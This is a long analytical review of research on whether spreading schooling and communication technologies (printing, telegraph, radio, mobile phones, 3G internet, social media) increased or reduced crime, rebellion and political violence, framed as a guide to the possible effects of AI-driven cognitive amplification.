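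### Peace and suppressed conflict

If AI makes a dictatorship secure, open conflict may fall almost to zero. Fearon's bargaining model shows how citizens could still end up worse off. Suppose they have a 30% chance of winning a revolt, and would lose the equivalent of a tenth of everything at stake by fighting, whether or not they win. They will then revolt unless the ruler gives them at least 20% of it, perhaps as wages, public services or rights. If surveillance cuts their chance of winning to 5%, they would expect to lose more than they gain by revolting, so the ruler can keep everything without provoking a revolt.

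We can use Kuran's distinction to tell this kind of quiet from peace. He defines a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot. A country without protests is probably at peace if most people would vote to keep the government. If most would vote to remove it but don't dare say so, the ruler is suppressing a conflict that still exists. People in China protested less when police AI weakened the effect of protest-friendly weather, but that doesn't show that fewer of them had grievances.

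A simple count of conflicts doesn't show this difference. Suppose a hypothetical dictatorship kills 50 critics a year and always holds 5,000 political prisoners. The table compares 30 more years of it with a revolt in the first year that kills 1,000 people.

| Over 30 years | No revolt | Revolt, then freedom | Revolt, then a similar dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflicts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
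| Deaths in the revolt | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Political killings | 1,500 | 0 | 1,450 |
| Years spent in prison by critics | 150,000 | 0 | 145,000 |

The country without a revolt has the fewest armed conflicts, but it has 500 more deaths than the country that becomes free, as well as 150,000 years of imprisonment. Amplification that helped citizens overthrow their ruler could therefore increase conflict in the short run and still save lives.

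It could also cost lives, because revolts often replace one dictator with another. Kuran observes that revolutionary governments invariably repress and indoctrinate people, including some who risked their lives for the revolution. He suggests that the new leaders remember how quickly support for the old government collapsed and fear that the same could happen to them. A revolt may also leave a country stuck halfway between dictatorship and democracy, and countries in that state can be violent.

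In the example, a revolt reduces the expected number of deaths only if it has at least a 66% chance of bringing freedom. If the dictatorship would otherwise last 60 years, a 32% chance is enough. Surveillance that keeps a ruler secure for longer therefore increases the number of deaths expected without a revolt, but it also makes a revolt less likely to succeed.

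## What the spread of schooling did to violence and rebellion

The spread of schooling is the closest historical precedent for amplifying nearly everyone's cognitive abilities, and rulers paid for much of it by building schools. *Education as Liberation?* (Friedman, Kremer and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average working-age person in a low-income country had 1.8 years of education in 1960 and over five by 2000.

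Schooling is an imperfect comparison for cognitive amplification because schools do more than improve reasoning. They raise people's wages, which gives them more to lose from prison or war. They occupy teenagers at the age when they are most likely to get into trouble. They also teach loyalty to the state. A fall in violence after schools open therefore doesn't show that better reasoning caused it, and a memory drug or an AI assistant might have none of these other effects.

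### Schooling laws and crime

People with more schooling commit fewer crimes, but the crime may explain the schooling, because a teenager who already makes good money from theft has little reason to finish school. *The Effect of Education on Crime* (Lochner and Moretti, 2002) addresses this problem with a natural experiment. American states changed the number of years children had to attend school at different times, so some men got more schooling than others for reasons unrelated to their characters.

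An extra year of school reduced the share of white men in prison by 0.10 percentage points and the share of black men by 0.37 points. Schooling was not already rising before the laws changed, and states that lengthened it did not spend more on fighting crime. The effects on arrests were largest for murder, assault and car theft. In a separate survey, men with more schooling admitted to fewer crimes, so they were not just better at avoiding arrest.

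Lochner and Moretti suggest that school raises wages and may also make people more patient. Suppose a man can steal $100 in the time it takes him to earn $60, and the risk of being punished next year is as bad to him as losing $60 then. If he cares about next year only half as much as about today, he counts that risk as $30, which is less than the extra $40 he gets by stealing, so he steals. He would stop if school had raised his earnings to $80, because stealing would then get him only $20 extra. He would also stop if school had taught him to care three quarters as much about next year as about today, because he would then count the risk as $45. Amplification might also make people look further ahead, but whether it raises their wages depends on what employers will pay.

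According to *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003), low wages tend to go with property crime, but researchers usually find that violent crime is unrelated to economic opportunity. Since schooling reduced murder and assault, higher wages are probably not the whole explanation for its effect on crime. They could still be part of it, because a well-paid man loses more income during a long sentence.

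Measured ability doesn't seem to explain the link between schooling and prison either. When Lochner and Moretti compared men with similar scores on a military aptitude test and similar family backgrounds, the link was about as strong as before. School therefore seems to do something for these men that the test doesn't measure.

Later reforms suggest that school reduces crime simply by keeping teenagers supervised. Bell, Costa and Machin (2022), in *Why does education reduce crime?*, studied American states that raised the school leaving age between 1980 and 2010. Crime fell, and part of the reduction lasted into adulthood, yet the reforms had at best very modest effects on education and wages. According to a summary by the research institute IZA, people who avoid trouble during their school years tend to stay out of it later. Other activities that kept teenagers busy, such as a football club,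 might have had a similar effect.

### Schooling and civil war

Civil wars are too rare for us to learn much about them from a change in one state's law, so most of what we know comes from comparing countries. *ABC's, 123's, and the Golden Rule* (Thyne, 2006) covers 160 countries from 1980 to 1999, when 49 civil wars began. In an average year, a country had about a 1 in 60 chance of entering one. For each measure, the table compares the predicted risk in a country one standard deviation above average with the risk in an otherwise similar country one standard deviation below.

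| Measure of education | Difference in the risk of civil war |
|---|---|
| Primary school enrolment | 73% lower |
| Boys' secondary enrolment | 68% lower |
| All secondary enrolment | 63% lower |
| Government spending on education | 54% lower |
| Adult literacy | 43% lower |
| University enrolment | No clear difference |

The results for spending, literacy and overall secondary enrolment could more easily be due to chance than the other two.

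The idea that better reasoning prevents war doesn't explain this pattern particularly well. Adult literacy comes closest to measuring what adults can do, and it has the weakest link of the five. Children in primary school are mostly too young to rebel, so the strong link with their enrolment probably reflects more than their reasoning. Thyne thinks parents see a new school as a sign that the government cares about them. Former fighters in Sierra Leone repeatedly told interviewers that they had joined partly because they couldn't get an education. In Sudan, the south had roughly 45% of the population but less than 14% of the primary schools, and it fought the government for 22 years.

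Peace may also help schools. Lai and Thyne (2007), in *The Effect of Civil War on Education, 1980–97*, found that education spending and enrolment fall during civil wars, which can destroy school buildings and drive away teachers. Thyne's earlier analysis accounted for war in the previous year, but a government losing control may neglect its schools long before fighting starts.

Many other researchers have found the same association. *Does Education Lead to Pacification?* (Østby, Urdal and Dupuy, 2018) reviewed the statistical evidence and described an emerging consensus that education generally has a pacifying effect, with terrorism and genocide as exceptions. The review covered 42 studies published between 1996 and 2016, according to the American Educational Research Association's *Does More Education Stem Political Violence?* But the studies' agreement is less reassuring if they share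 a flaw. As Rohner and Saia point out in *Books not bullets*, well-governed and richer countries may have both better schools and fewer wars.

Rohner and Saia's *Education and Conflict* (2019) offers better evidence because it studies an Indonesian programme that built tens of thousands of primary schools in the 1970s, more in some districts than in others. Rohner and Saia collected records of political violence in 289 districts and found that building schools reduced that violence. Higher incomes and greater trust between religious groups seem to have contributed.

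How evenly a country spreads its schooling matters too. *Polarized Education Levels and Civil War* (2016), a working paper covering 146 countries from 1950 to 2014, finds that civil war is more likely where some citizens are highly educated and others have hardly any education. It suggests this is because the two groups come to want and believe very different things. Østby and Urdal's policy brief *Education and Conflict* (2011), based on 30 studies, also lists educational inequality between groups as a risk. This supports the worry about uneven amplification, although unequal schooling usually comes with unequal land, jobs and political power.

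### Schools that governments built to produce obedience

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that rulers in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary education after rebellions because they wanted the next generation to obey. In twelve countries that had a civil war under a non-democratic government, about 20% of children were in primary school just before the war. Over the next 20 years, enrolment rose about 11 percentage points more than it would have if it had followed the trend in countries without a war.

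Chile shows how this happened. Before 1859, President Manuel Montt mentioned primary schools only briefly in his annual speeches to Congress. That year, radicals in the mining province of Atacama raised an army that at first outnumbered the government's four to one. A month after defeating them, Montt told Congress that the disorder came from the ignorance and bad habits of the masses, and that schools were the most urgent remedy. Congress had failed to pass national schooling bills in 1843 and 1849, but it passed one in 1860.

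The government then opened more new schools in Atacama than anywhere else. The rebels had demanded less Church influence in politics, and the new schools taught Catholic doctrine, so the government was probably not trying to win them over. One children's textbook included the line "if you are a subject, you must obey and behave well".

This is evidence about what rulers wanted, and it doesn't show that the lessons worked. But it does make it harder to tell why a well-schooled country is peaceful. Indonesia's military ruler, Suharto, also wanted schools to teach children to accept authority without question. Some of the fall in violence that Rohner and Saia found could therefore have come from people keeping their grievances to themselves.

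### A scholarship trial in Kenya

Friedman and colleagues tested whether schooling makes people obedient, using a scholarship programme that a Dutch charity had assigned at random. In 34 primary schools in western Kenya, sixth-grade girls competed for awards worth about $38 over two years, which went to the top 15%. Another 35 schools had no competition. Four to five years later, the researchers interviewed 1,387 of the girls, then aged 17 to 21.

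The programme had raised the girls' abilities. Girls from the competing schools scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the other girls on a set of tests that included Raven puzzles, the kind used in the Warwick cooperation experiments. About 39% had attended secondary school, compared with 30% of the others.

They had also become less deferential, even though teachers at their schools beat pupils and taught by rote. Support for a man's right to beat his wife and children fell from 0.25 to about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The young women knew more about politics and read newspapers more often. They were less satisfied with Kenya's government and economy, even though the economy was growing well, and more inclined to think citizens should question their leaders.

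The young women were no more likely to plan to vote, join community groups or prefer democracy. But about 29% agreed that violence is sometimes necessary for a just cause in Kenyan politics, compared with 23% in the other schools. Friedman and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. The margin of error is almost as large as the difference, and a second measure, which accounted for how strongly people held their view, showed no clear effect. The survey recorded opinions, and nobody knows whether any of these women became more likely to take part in violence.

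The prize money can't explain the main results, since they also held among girls whose earlier marks gave them little chance of winning. Those girls learned more because pupils and teachers in the competing schools attended more often and apparently worked harder.

The trial also exposed a bias in ordinary surveys. In the schools without a competition, girls with higher scores were only slightly less satisfied with the authorities, but the experiment implied that the same gain in scores reduces satisfaction more than six times as much. Friedman and colleagues explain that children who resent authority tend to leave strict schools early or are expelled, so the best-educated adults are partly those who were most willing to obey in the first place. Anyone who compares adults with more and less schooling could easily miss how much schooling encourages defiance.

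### The education of militants

After the attacks of September 2001, many politicians and academics proposed fighting terrorism with schools and aid. Krueger and Malečková found little reason to expect this to work. They used obituaries to compare 129 fighters from the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, who died between 1982 and 1994, with Lebanese people of similar age. Among the fighters whose education they could trace, 47% had attended secondary school or university, compared with 38% of the population. The fighters were also slightly less likely to be poor.

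These differences are small, and the one in education is no longer clear after adjusting for age and region. The obituaries gave the education of only 78 fighters, and most of the men had died in operations such as attacks on military posts. It is fairer to conclude that schooling didn't keep people out of Hezbollah than that it drew them in.

Recruiters may also have preferred educated volunteers. If volunteers were as educated as the general population, Hezbollah would have needed to accept educated ones only about 1.45 times as readily as others to end up with 47% educated recruits. A leader of the Palestinian movement Hamas told an interviewer that the group's biggest problem was choosing among all the young men who wanted to go on suicide missions. In that situation, amplification would give the organisation more capable attackers without making anyone more willing to kill.

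Opinion polls suggest that schooling does not reduce support for violence. In a December 2001 survey of 1,357 Palestinians, 72% of illiterate people and 86% of those with secondary schooling supported armed attacks against Israeli targets. Unemployed people were less supportive than merchants and professionals. The survey took place during one of the worst periods of the conflict, so it is weak evidence about militants elsewhere. But a study of 3,100 US counties found that hate groups were more common where more adults had finished high school, and that their presence was unrelated to unemployment.

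Better prospects may deter a thief, as Becker's theory of crime predicts, but they matter much less to someone who expects to die for a cause. Education may also lead such a person to follow politics more closely.

### Educated people without matching jobs

A rumour quickly spread that Mohamed Bouazizi, the street vendor whose protest began the Arab Spring in Tunisia in 2010, had a university degree. He didn't, but Campante and Chor, in *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, think people believed it because so many Tunisian graduates couldn't find decent work. Eight of the 20 countries where average schooling rose the most between 1980 and 2010 belonged to the Arab League, including Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Jobs hadn't kept up with schooling, and Egyptians with some college education earned 13 times as much in the United States as similar people did in Egypt.

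Frustration is the obvious explanation, and in one poll after the revolution, 64% of Egyptian protesters gave poor living standards or lack of jobs as their main reason. Campante and Chor add that people without good jobs give up less income when they protest. A lawyer who spends a day organising a march loses a day's fees, while an unemployed law graduate with the same skills loses almost nothing. People can use the skills they gain from education at work or in politics, and they use them more in politics when work pays badly.

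The available data fit this account. Across 40 countries, people with at least some secondary education were more willing to demonstrate where schooling had grown quickly, but only if unemployment was also high. From 1990 to 2009, a country was more likely to change its leader when rising schooling coincided with high unemployment. Rising schooling alone made no clear difference. Campante and Chor stress that they haven't shown cause and effect.

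Campante and Chor also looked at what form the pressure took. Among countries with this combination outside the Middle East, 13 of 19 changed their leader between 2005 and 2009, mostly in democracies where voters could replace a leader at an election. In the Middle East, only two of eight did. Outside the region, only Kazakhstan had a similar combination and a similarly low democracy score, and they wrote that instability there wouldn't shock them. Deadly unrest broke out in Kazakhstan in January 2022. They also thought China might become less stable if its economy stopped producing enough jobs for its graduates, but no comparable upheaval has followed there. Two cases are too few to test the theory, but they show that its predictions could fail.

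The complexity scientist Peter Turchin argues more broadly that societies become unstable when they produce more would-be elites than there are elite positions, especially if ordinary people's living standards are stagnating and the state is short of money. Some of the disappointed candidates then use their skills to organise discontent. Robespierre and Lenin, for example, had both trained as lawyers. In 2010 Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the following decade, and the United States did have more riots and political violence by 2020.

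If 100 people compete for 50 positions, 50 are disappointed. If the candidates double to 200 and the positions grow only to 60, 140 are disappointed, nearly three times as many. Amplification could have this effect if it made many more people capable of being judges or ministers, since a country needs only so many of each.

Critics object that there is no agreed way to count would-be elites or the positions open to them, which makes it easy to fit the theory to past events. One successful forecast is also weak evidence when a pandemic and much else happened in the same year. Statistical research on civil war gives Turchin little support. Thyne found no clear link between university enrolment and civil war, and Østby and Urdal concluded that a rapid expansion of higher education is not a threat.

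Both sides could be right if surplus graduates cause unrest that stops short of war. University students in Sierra Leone began protesting against one-party rule in the 1980s, but backed away when the government responded harshly. The violent movement that followed drew on unemployed young people with little schooling. Educated people may be more willing to march than to fight, because even a graduate without a job has prospects to lose.

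### Pinker's case for reason

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that better reasoning helped make the world less violent. Scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century, especially on questions that require abstract thinking. When the psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed peasants in Soviet Central Asia around 1930, one of them saw nothing in common between a fish and a crow, because one swims and the other flies. A schoolchild learns to answer that both are animals. Pinker thinks this kind of abstract thinking also helps people imagine themselves in a stranger's position, notice when they claim a right they deny to others, and treat violence as a problem to solve instead of a contest to win.

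The step from reasoning about fish and crows to supporting human rights is plausible but hard to test. Pinker supports it partly with findings that more able people cooperate more in games, and partly with studies, including Thyne's, showing that better-schooled countries have fewer civil wars. The evidence on games has since become stronger, though it comes from pairs of people playing repeatedly. The evidence on civil war still can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of good government.

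The timing also fits Pinker's argument poorly. Homicide in England had been falling for centuries before most children went to school. The American murder rate roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1980, while test scores kept rising. Germany had one of the best-schooled populations in the world when it started the Second World War, and Østby and colleagues cite evidence that people who carry out genocide have more education than average. Pinker treats reason as one of several causes, so these cases don't refute his argument, but they do show that other forces can outweigh reason's effect.

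Abstract thinking can also contribute to violence. It lets people see a stranger as a fellow human being, but it can also let them see a neighbour as a member of an enemy class.

### How much of the effect was ability

Only a few of these findings come from designs that can show cause and effect, and each of them changed something besides ability.

| What changed | Effect | Explanations other than better reasoning |
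|---|---|---|
| Earlier American schooling laws | Less crime | Higher wages |
| American reforms, 1980–2010 | Less crime | Supervision of teenagers |
| Indonesian school building | Less political violence | Higher incomes, trust, obedience |
| Kenyan scholarship competition | Less deference, perhaps more acceptance of political violence | Contact with the wider world at secondary school |

The Kenyan trial comes closest to separating the effect of ability from the other effects of schooling. Test scores rose, but few of the young women can have gained much income from their education, because more than half were still studying. Their schools encouraged obedience, yet the women became less willing to accept authority, and there was no sign that they had become more peaceful. After the American reforms, by contrast, crime fell although people learned hardly anything extra.

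This suggests that much of the peace that came with mass schooling was due to jobs, supervision and government services, and that ability itself mainly made people less willing to put up with how others treated them. This interpretation relies heavily on one trial with girls in one Kenyan district, and the gain in ability was modest. Lochner and Moretti's results on violent crime are also consistent with patience or foresight having a calming effect.

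If this is right, people who become more capable without better prospects could be harder to govern peacefully than we would expect from mass schooling. Printing presses, radios and mobile phones are a useful comparison because they gave people new abilities without also giving them jobs or filling their days with school.

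## What printing, radio, phones and the internet did to conflict

In August 1858, a telegraph cable connected Ireland with Newfoundland for the first time, and many people hoped it would bring peace. President James Buchanan told Queen Victoria that the cable might be "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship", in a message The Spectator printed that month. The *Bristol Mirror* predicted "bonds of peace", according to The Orkney News' *Europe and America are united by Telegraph* (2026). One journalist, whose article is in the Walt Whitman Archive, was delighted that the whole world could now "reason together".

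The 1858 Atlantic telegraph cable worked for about three weeks. It had been called a bond of peace, but the British government soon used it to manage its army. The log in *Messages Carried by the 1858 Atlantic Telegraph Cable* (History of the Atlantic Cable) shows that some of its last messages were orders from London telling two regiments in Canada not to sail home, because a crisis in India had ended, which saved £50,000. Telegraph lines had also linked the American North and South for more than a decade when they went to war in 1861.

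Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of wireless telegraphy, was just as hopeful. He told the journalist Narodny (1912), in *Marconi's Plans for the World*, that the wireless era "will make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous". The First World War began less than two years later. By 1917, Marconi was an Italian senator. Sunday Magazine's *Marconi on the War Needs and Ideals of Italy* describes an article in which he explained to American readers why Italy could not have stayed neutral.

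### Faster messages in a crisis

These forecasts had some basis, because slow messages can cause wars. In June 1812, the United States declared war on Britain two days after the British government announced that it would lift the trade restrictions that were one of America's main grievances. A telegraph might have prevented that war, though the fighting continued after the news arrived because the two countries had other quarrels.

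But delay can also help. In *Under the Wire*, the historian David Paull Nickles argues that the telegraph left governments less time to reflect. In a review of the book, Steury (2004) adds that public opinion had usually formed after a crisis was over, but could now influence decisions while tempers were still high. In late 1861, a US warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British mail steamer. The Atlantic cable was not working, so each message took nearly two weeks to cross the ocean, and both governments had time to calm down before the Americans released the men.

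But fast communication doesn't explain the worst case, the First World War. In 1914, Austria-Hungary took more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to send Serbia an ultimatum. According to History News Network, the German Kaiser and the Russian Tsar began exchanging personal telegrams on 29 July, and they were at war within days. Leaders can bluff by telegram as quickly as they can tell the truth, so the telegraph does little to solve Fearon's problem of hidden resolve.

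Telegrams were also easy to intercept. In 1917, British codebreakers read a German telegram offering to help Mexico regain territory from the United States, and passed it to the Americans. The United States entered the war about a month after the offer became public, though German submarine attacks had already made its entry likely.

### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. In 1517, Martin Luther attacked abuses in the Catholic Church, and printers soon spread his arguments across the German-speaking lands. Historians have long disagreed about whether the Protestant Reformation could have happened without the press.

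A city full of literate merchants might have welcomed both printers and Protestants, so simply comparing cities can't show whether printing spread Protestantism. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tried to isolate the effect of printing by using cities' distance from Mainz. The first printers were Gutenberg's assistants, who carried the craft outwards from Mainz, so nearer cities were more likely to get a press. If being close to Mainz had no other effect on a city's religion, any extra Protestantism near Mainz must be due to printing. On this assumption, having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530. The effect fell to 44 points by 1560 and 29 by 1600, as politics became more important.

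These figures may be much less certain than they appear. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, notes that more than 120 cities already had presses by 1480, so distance from Mainz can hardly have determined which cities had one by 1500. Distance can also produce strong correlations by accident, because neighbouring cities resemble each other in many ways. An earlier study had used distance from Wittenberg, Luther's home town, to predict which cities became Protestant. When Zhao replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places, distance from 24 of them also predicted Protestantism. One was Rome, and the same reasoning would imply that living closer to Rome made people more Protestant. In computer simulations where an idea spread from one random point, distance from an unrelated point was statistically significant 94% of the time.

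Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, offer better evidence by studying competition between printers. A printer's death could change the number of competing firms in a city for reasons unrelated to religion, so the researchers used these deaths to isolate the effect of competition. Cities with more competition when Luther began writing went on to produce more Protestant material and were more likely to pass new laws on public schooling and poor relief. One extra firm cut local book prices by 25%, and Dittmar and Seabold think this pressure pushed printers to look for something different to sell. An earlier version, *Media, markets and institutional change*, finds that competition mattered most where feudal lords had the most power over the city government.

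So printing probably helped convert cities to Protestantism, especially where no single firm controlled the local press. It is harder to say how much of the violence that followed was due to printing, because these studies measure conversions and laws, not deaths. The German Peasants' War of 1524 to 1526 killed perhaps 100,000 people, and the Thirty Years' War killed millions. Rulers also fought over land and power, as they had before printing.

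### A manual for hunting witches

Printers also sold instructions for persecution. In 1487 a Dominican inquisitor, Heinrich Kramer, published the *Malleus maleficarum*, the first printed handbook for witch-hunters. It taught that witches belonged to a satanic conspiracy, and it told magistrates how to investigate, torture and convict them. It went through 28 editions when most books had only one. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

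In records from 553 central European cities, the odds that a city would hold its first witch trial were about 30% higher when printers had produced nearly three editions of the book in the previous decade, rather than the typical one. Cities were also more likely to start holding trials if they had more trading partners or if nearby cities had already held trials, which suggests that magistrates copied each other.

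The evidence that the book itself mattered is weaker than the 30% suggests. Cities near where it was printed were no more likely to hold trials than distant ones. The link therefore depends entirely on timing, and anything else that changed in the same decades could explain it. Leeson and Russ argue in *Witch Trials* that Catholic and Protestant churches competed for followers by showing how well they could protect people from witches. In their data on more than 43,000 accused people in 21 countries, trials were most intense where the two churches competed hardest.

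The odds of a first trial were linked more strongly to how a city was governed than to the book. They were 82% lower in cities of the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance run by merchants. Self-government didn't protect people from persecution, since the odds were nearly six times as high in cities that governed themselves or answered only to the emperor.

The *Malleus* was a learned book for theologians and judges, who were among the best-educated people in Europe. They could follow its long argument about witches, but they had no reliable way to test whether its premises were true.

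### Radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority in about a hundred days. The radio station RTLM, which allies of the killers had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and demanded their extermination. It also made clear that the new government would not punish anyone for killing them or taking their property.

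RTLM's effect is hard to measure, because people who already hated Tutsis may have been keener to listen. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to get around this. Of two similar villages at the same distance from a transmitter, one may have a clear view of it while the other sits behind a ridge. Only the first can hear RTLM, for a reason unrelated to how the villagers feel about their Tutsi neighbours. If more people in the first village joined the killing, the broadcasts are the likely cause.

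Yanagizawa-Drott mapped radio reception across the country and compared it with the number of people prosecuted for genocide crimes in each village. Participation was 12 to 13% higher where coverage was one standard deviation greater. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference, so the message seems to have mattered, not just access to a radio signal.

The estimates attribute the actions of about 51,000 of the 509,000 people prosecuted, or 10%, to RTLM. The share was much larger for the organised militias that did most of the killing, at about 22,000 of 77,000. Only 6,000 of those 22,000 joined because their own village could hear the station. The other 16,000 joined because neighbouring villages could. Militia members who had heard the broadcasts probably came to recruit them. Studies that only compare listeners with non-listeners would miss this second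 group.

These figures count participants, not deaths, and courts may have missed killers in villages where few witnesses survived. They also imply that about 90% of participants would have taken part without RTLM. The government already had soldiers, officials and militias in place.

Years later, radio had the opposite effect in Rwanda. The new government used Radio Rwanda to promote a shared national identity. In experiments, people from villages with good reception were more trusting of members of the other ethnic group, and more willing to meet them face to face, than people from villages where hills blocked the signal.

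### The same transmitters under two governments

In 2015, the economist Maja Adena and colleagues used the location and power of radio transmitters to compare places in Germany with stronger and weaker signals in the 1920s and 1930s. While the democratic Weimar government controlled political broadcasts, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and immediately put Nazi propaganda on the air. By the election that March, radio was helping the party.

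Listeners can't have become much less educated or intelligent in a few weeks, and their equipment was the same, so control of the stations is the most convincing explanation for the change.

After the Nazis had consolidated their rule, radio led more ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of antisemitism, but radio reduced denunciations where antisemitism had historically been low.

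### A soap opera about reconciliation

Broadcasters can also try to reduce conflict. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested this in Rwanda in an experiment published in 2009. For a year, groups of people in randomly chosen communities listened to a radio drama about two feuding villages, in which young people and two lovers stood up to leaders who encouraged violence. Groups in other communities listened to a drama about health.

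The reconciliation drama hardly changed what listeners personally believed about the causes of violence or how to prevent it, but it did change what they thought other people considered normal, for example about marrying into another group or speaking up when they disagreed. It also affected their behaviour. When every group was given a stereo and tapes of the programme to share at the end, the health groups tended to hand these to a local official without much discussion. The groups that had heard the drama were more likely to object, argue about it and decide to look after the stereo and tapes together.

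This fits Kuran's account of hidden opinions, in which people's behaviour depends on what they expect others to accept. It also suggests that a broadcast can reduce hostility without improving anyone's reasoning. The drama made people more willing to disagree openly, which is also a kind of conflict but does much less harm than following a leader into a massacre.

More discussion can also do harm. In eastern Congo, Paluck added a talk show to a similar radio drama in some areas, to encourage listeners to discuss the issues and imagine other people's point of view. Those listeners did talk more, but they also became less tolerant, thought more about their grievances and were less willing to help people they disliked.

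### Why mobile phones can help either side

Rebels can use phones to coordinate an ambush, but a farmer who sees them pass can also call the army. Before phones, the farmer might have had to walk to a police station in full view of the neighbours, so a private call makes informing much safer.

Suppose rebels plan 100 attacks a year and informants prevent 10% of them, so 90 succeed. Phones then let the rebels plan 130. If phones also help informants prevent 40% of attacks, only 78 succeed. But if people distrust the army, or the army is too weak to act on their tips, informants might prevent only 12%, and about 114 attacks would succeed.

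In a 2013 study, the political scientists Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and found that organised violence was more likely in squares with mobile phone coverage. But in 2015, Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that insurgent attacks in Iraq fell in areas that gained coverage between 2004 and 2009.

Iraq had a large American force that wanted tips and could act on them within hours. Many African governments had no such force. The Taliban in Afghanistan threatened phone companies and destroyed masts to get networks switched off at night, evidently because they thought phones could help their enemies.

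Part of the contrast may come from the data. The African study relied mostly on news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about an attack if witnesses can phone. When Weidmann later compared news reports from Afghanistan with military records, he found that phone coverage made the press more likely to report an attack. Some of the extra violence recorded in Africa may therefore have gone unreported without phones. This problem is less serious in the Iraq study, which used military records.

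Phones also help people protest. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei studied their effect on protest across Africa from 1998 to 2012, using the fact that phone networks spread more slowly where lightning often damages equipment. Phones increased protest during economic downturns but had little effect when the economy was doing well. This resembles Campante and Chor's finding that schooling was associated with political pressure mainly where jobs were scarce.

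### The internet and trust in government

In 2021, the economists Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya published a study of 3G, the first mobile technology that made it practical to browse the internet and watch videos on a phone. They combined data on its spread with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. On average, people's approval of their government fell as 3G arrived.

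Approval of the government fell only where it did not censor the internet, and fell most where it censored newspapers and television. People with 3G also became more aware of real corruption, for instance after the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about secret offshore companies, so some of the lost trust was deserved. This is roughly what we would expect from amplification that helps citizens uncover a government's failures. In Europe, though, populist parties gained, while moderate opposition parties did not.

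In a 2023 review of 496 studies of digital media and democracy, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found a similar mixture. Digital media tended to go with more political participation and knowledge, especially in autocracies and new democracies, but also with lower trust, more populism and more polarization, especially in established democracies. Most of the studies were correlational, but the smaller number that could identify causes had broadly similar results.

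Social media can contribute to violence as well as distrust. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied the Russian social network VK, which spread earlier in some cities because its founder's fellow students happened to come from them. Wider use led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. Similarly, Nazi radio was most effective where antisemitism was already strong.

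### Experiments on social media

Researchers can now change what people see online and measure the effects, which nobody could do with the printing press. The effects are smaller than public debate might suggest. Before the 2020 American election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied more than 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users and paid a random subset to leave the platform for six weeks. Leaving had almost no effect on how people felt about the other party.

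People in Bosnia who stopped using Facebook became slightly less favourable towards other ethnic groups. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues had asked them to stop around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when posts about the war are common. The change occurred mainly in people who lived among their own ethnic group, perhaps because Facebook was one of the few places where they met anyone else.

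What a platform shows people seems to matter more than whether they use it. In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used AI to find hostile political posts in the feeds of 1,256 American users of X. Moving these posts down the feed for about a week made people feel roughly 2 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and moving them up made people about 2 points colder. The researchers reordered the feeds through a browser add-on, without X's cooperation.

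Another experiment on X produced a different result. Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either a chronological or an algorithmic feed. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved some political opinions to the right over seven weeks, but didn't make people more hostile to the other party.

These experiments can't show what the world would be like without social media, because a person who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among friends, journalists and politicians who use it. In Rwanda, most of radio's effect on militias appeared in villages next to those with reception, so an experiment comparing individual listeners would have found only a small part of it.

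### Who controls the medium, and how fast it spreads

The table compares cases in which researchers could separate the effect of a medium from other local differences reasonably well.

| Medium | Who chose the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Presses in German-speaking cities | Competing firms | More Protestant ideas and new laws |
| German radio before 1933 | Weimar government | Slower growth in Nazi support |
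| German radio from 1933 | Nazi government | More Nazi support and denunciations |
| RTLM in 1994 | Allies of the killers | More participation in genocide |
| Radio Rwanda after the genocide | Government promoting unity | More trust between ethnic groups |
| Uncensored mobile internet | Many users and publishers | Lower approval of governments |

No arrangement in the table guarantees peace. Radio let a few people speak to a whole country, so its effect depended heavily on what those people wanted, as it does whenever a few people control a medium. When many people can publish, established authorities find it harder to keep the public's trust, whether or not they deserve it. Wider publishing can expose a corrupt minister, but it can also help a witch-hunter find readers.

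Local institutions also change how a medium affects conflict. Phones reduced violence in Iraq, where people could call in tips privately and someone could act on them. In Europe, people who lost faith in their government after 3G arrived could vote against it, while people in a dictatorship may only be able to stay quiet or protest.

We don't know whether new media do more harm when they spread quickly, because nobody has separated the effect of speed from the effects of what people printed or broadcast. RTLM had been broadcasting for only nine months when the Rwandan genocide began, and a society with longer experience of hate radio might have resisted it better. But Germans had lived with printed books for more than sixty years when Luther began writing, and a century of religious wars still followed. An answer would be useful now because AI assistants have spread within a few years.

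### Reaching more people and reasoning better

All these technologies changed which messages reached people and how easily they could reply, but none directly made anyone better at judging whether a message was true. A villager with a radio heard RTLM's claims about Tutsi plots but gained no new way to check them. Cognitive amplification might help such a villager notice that the claims made no sense.

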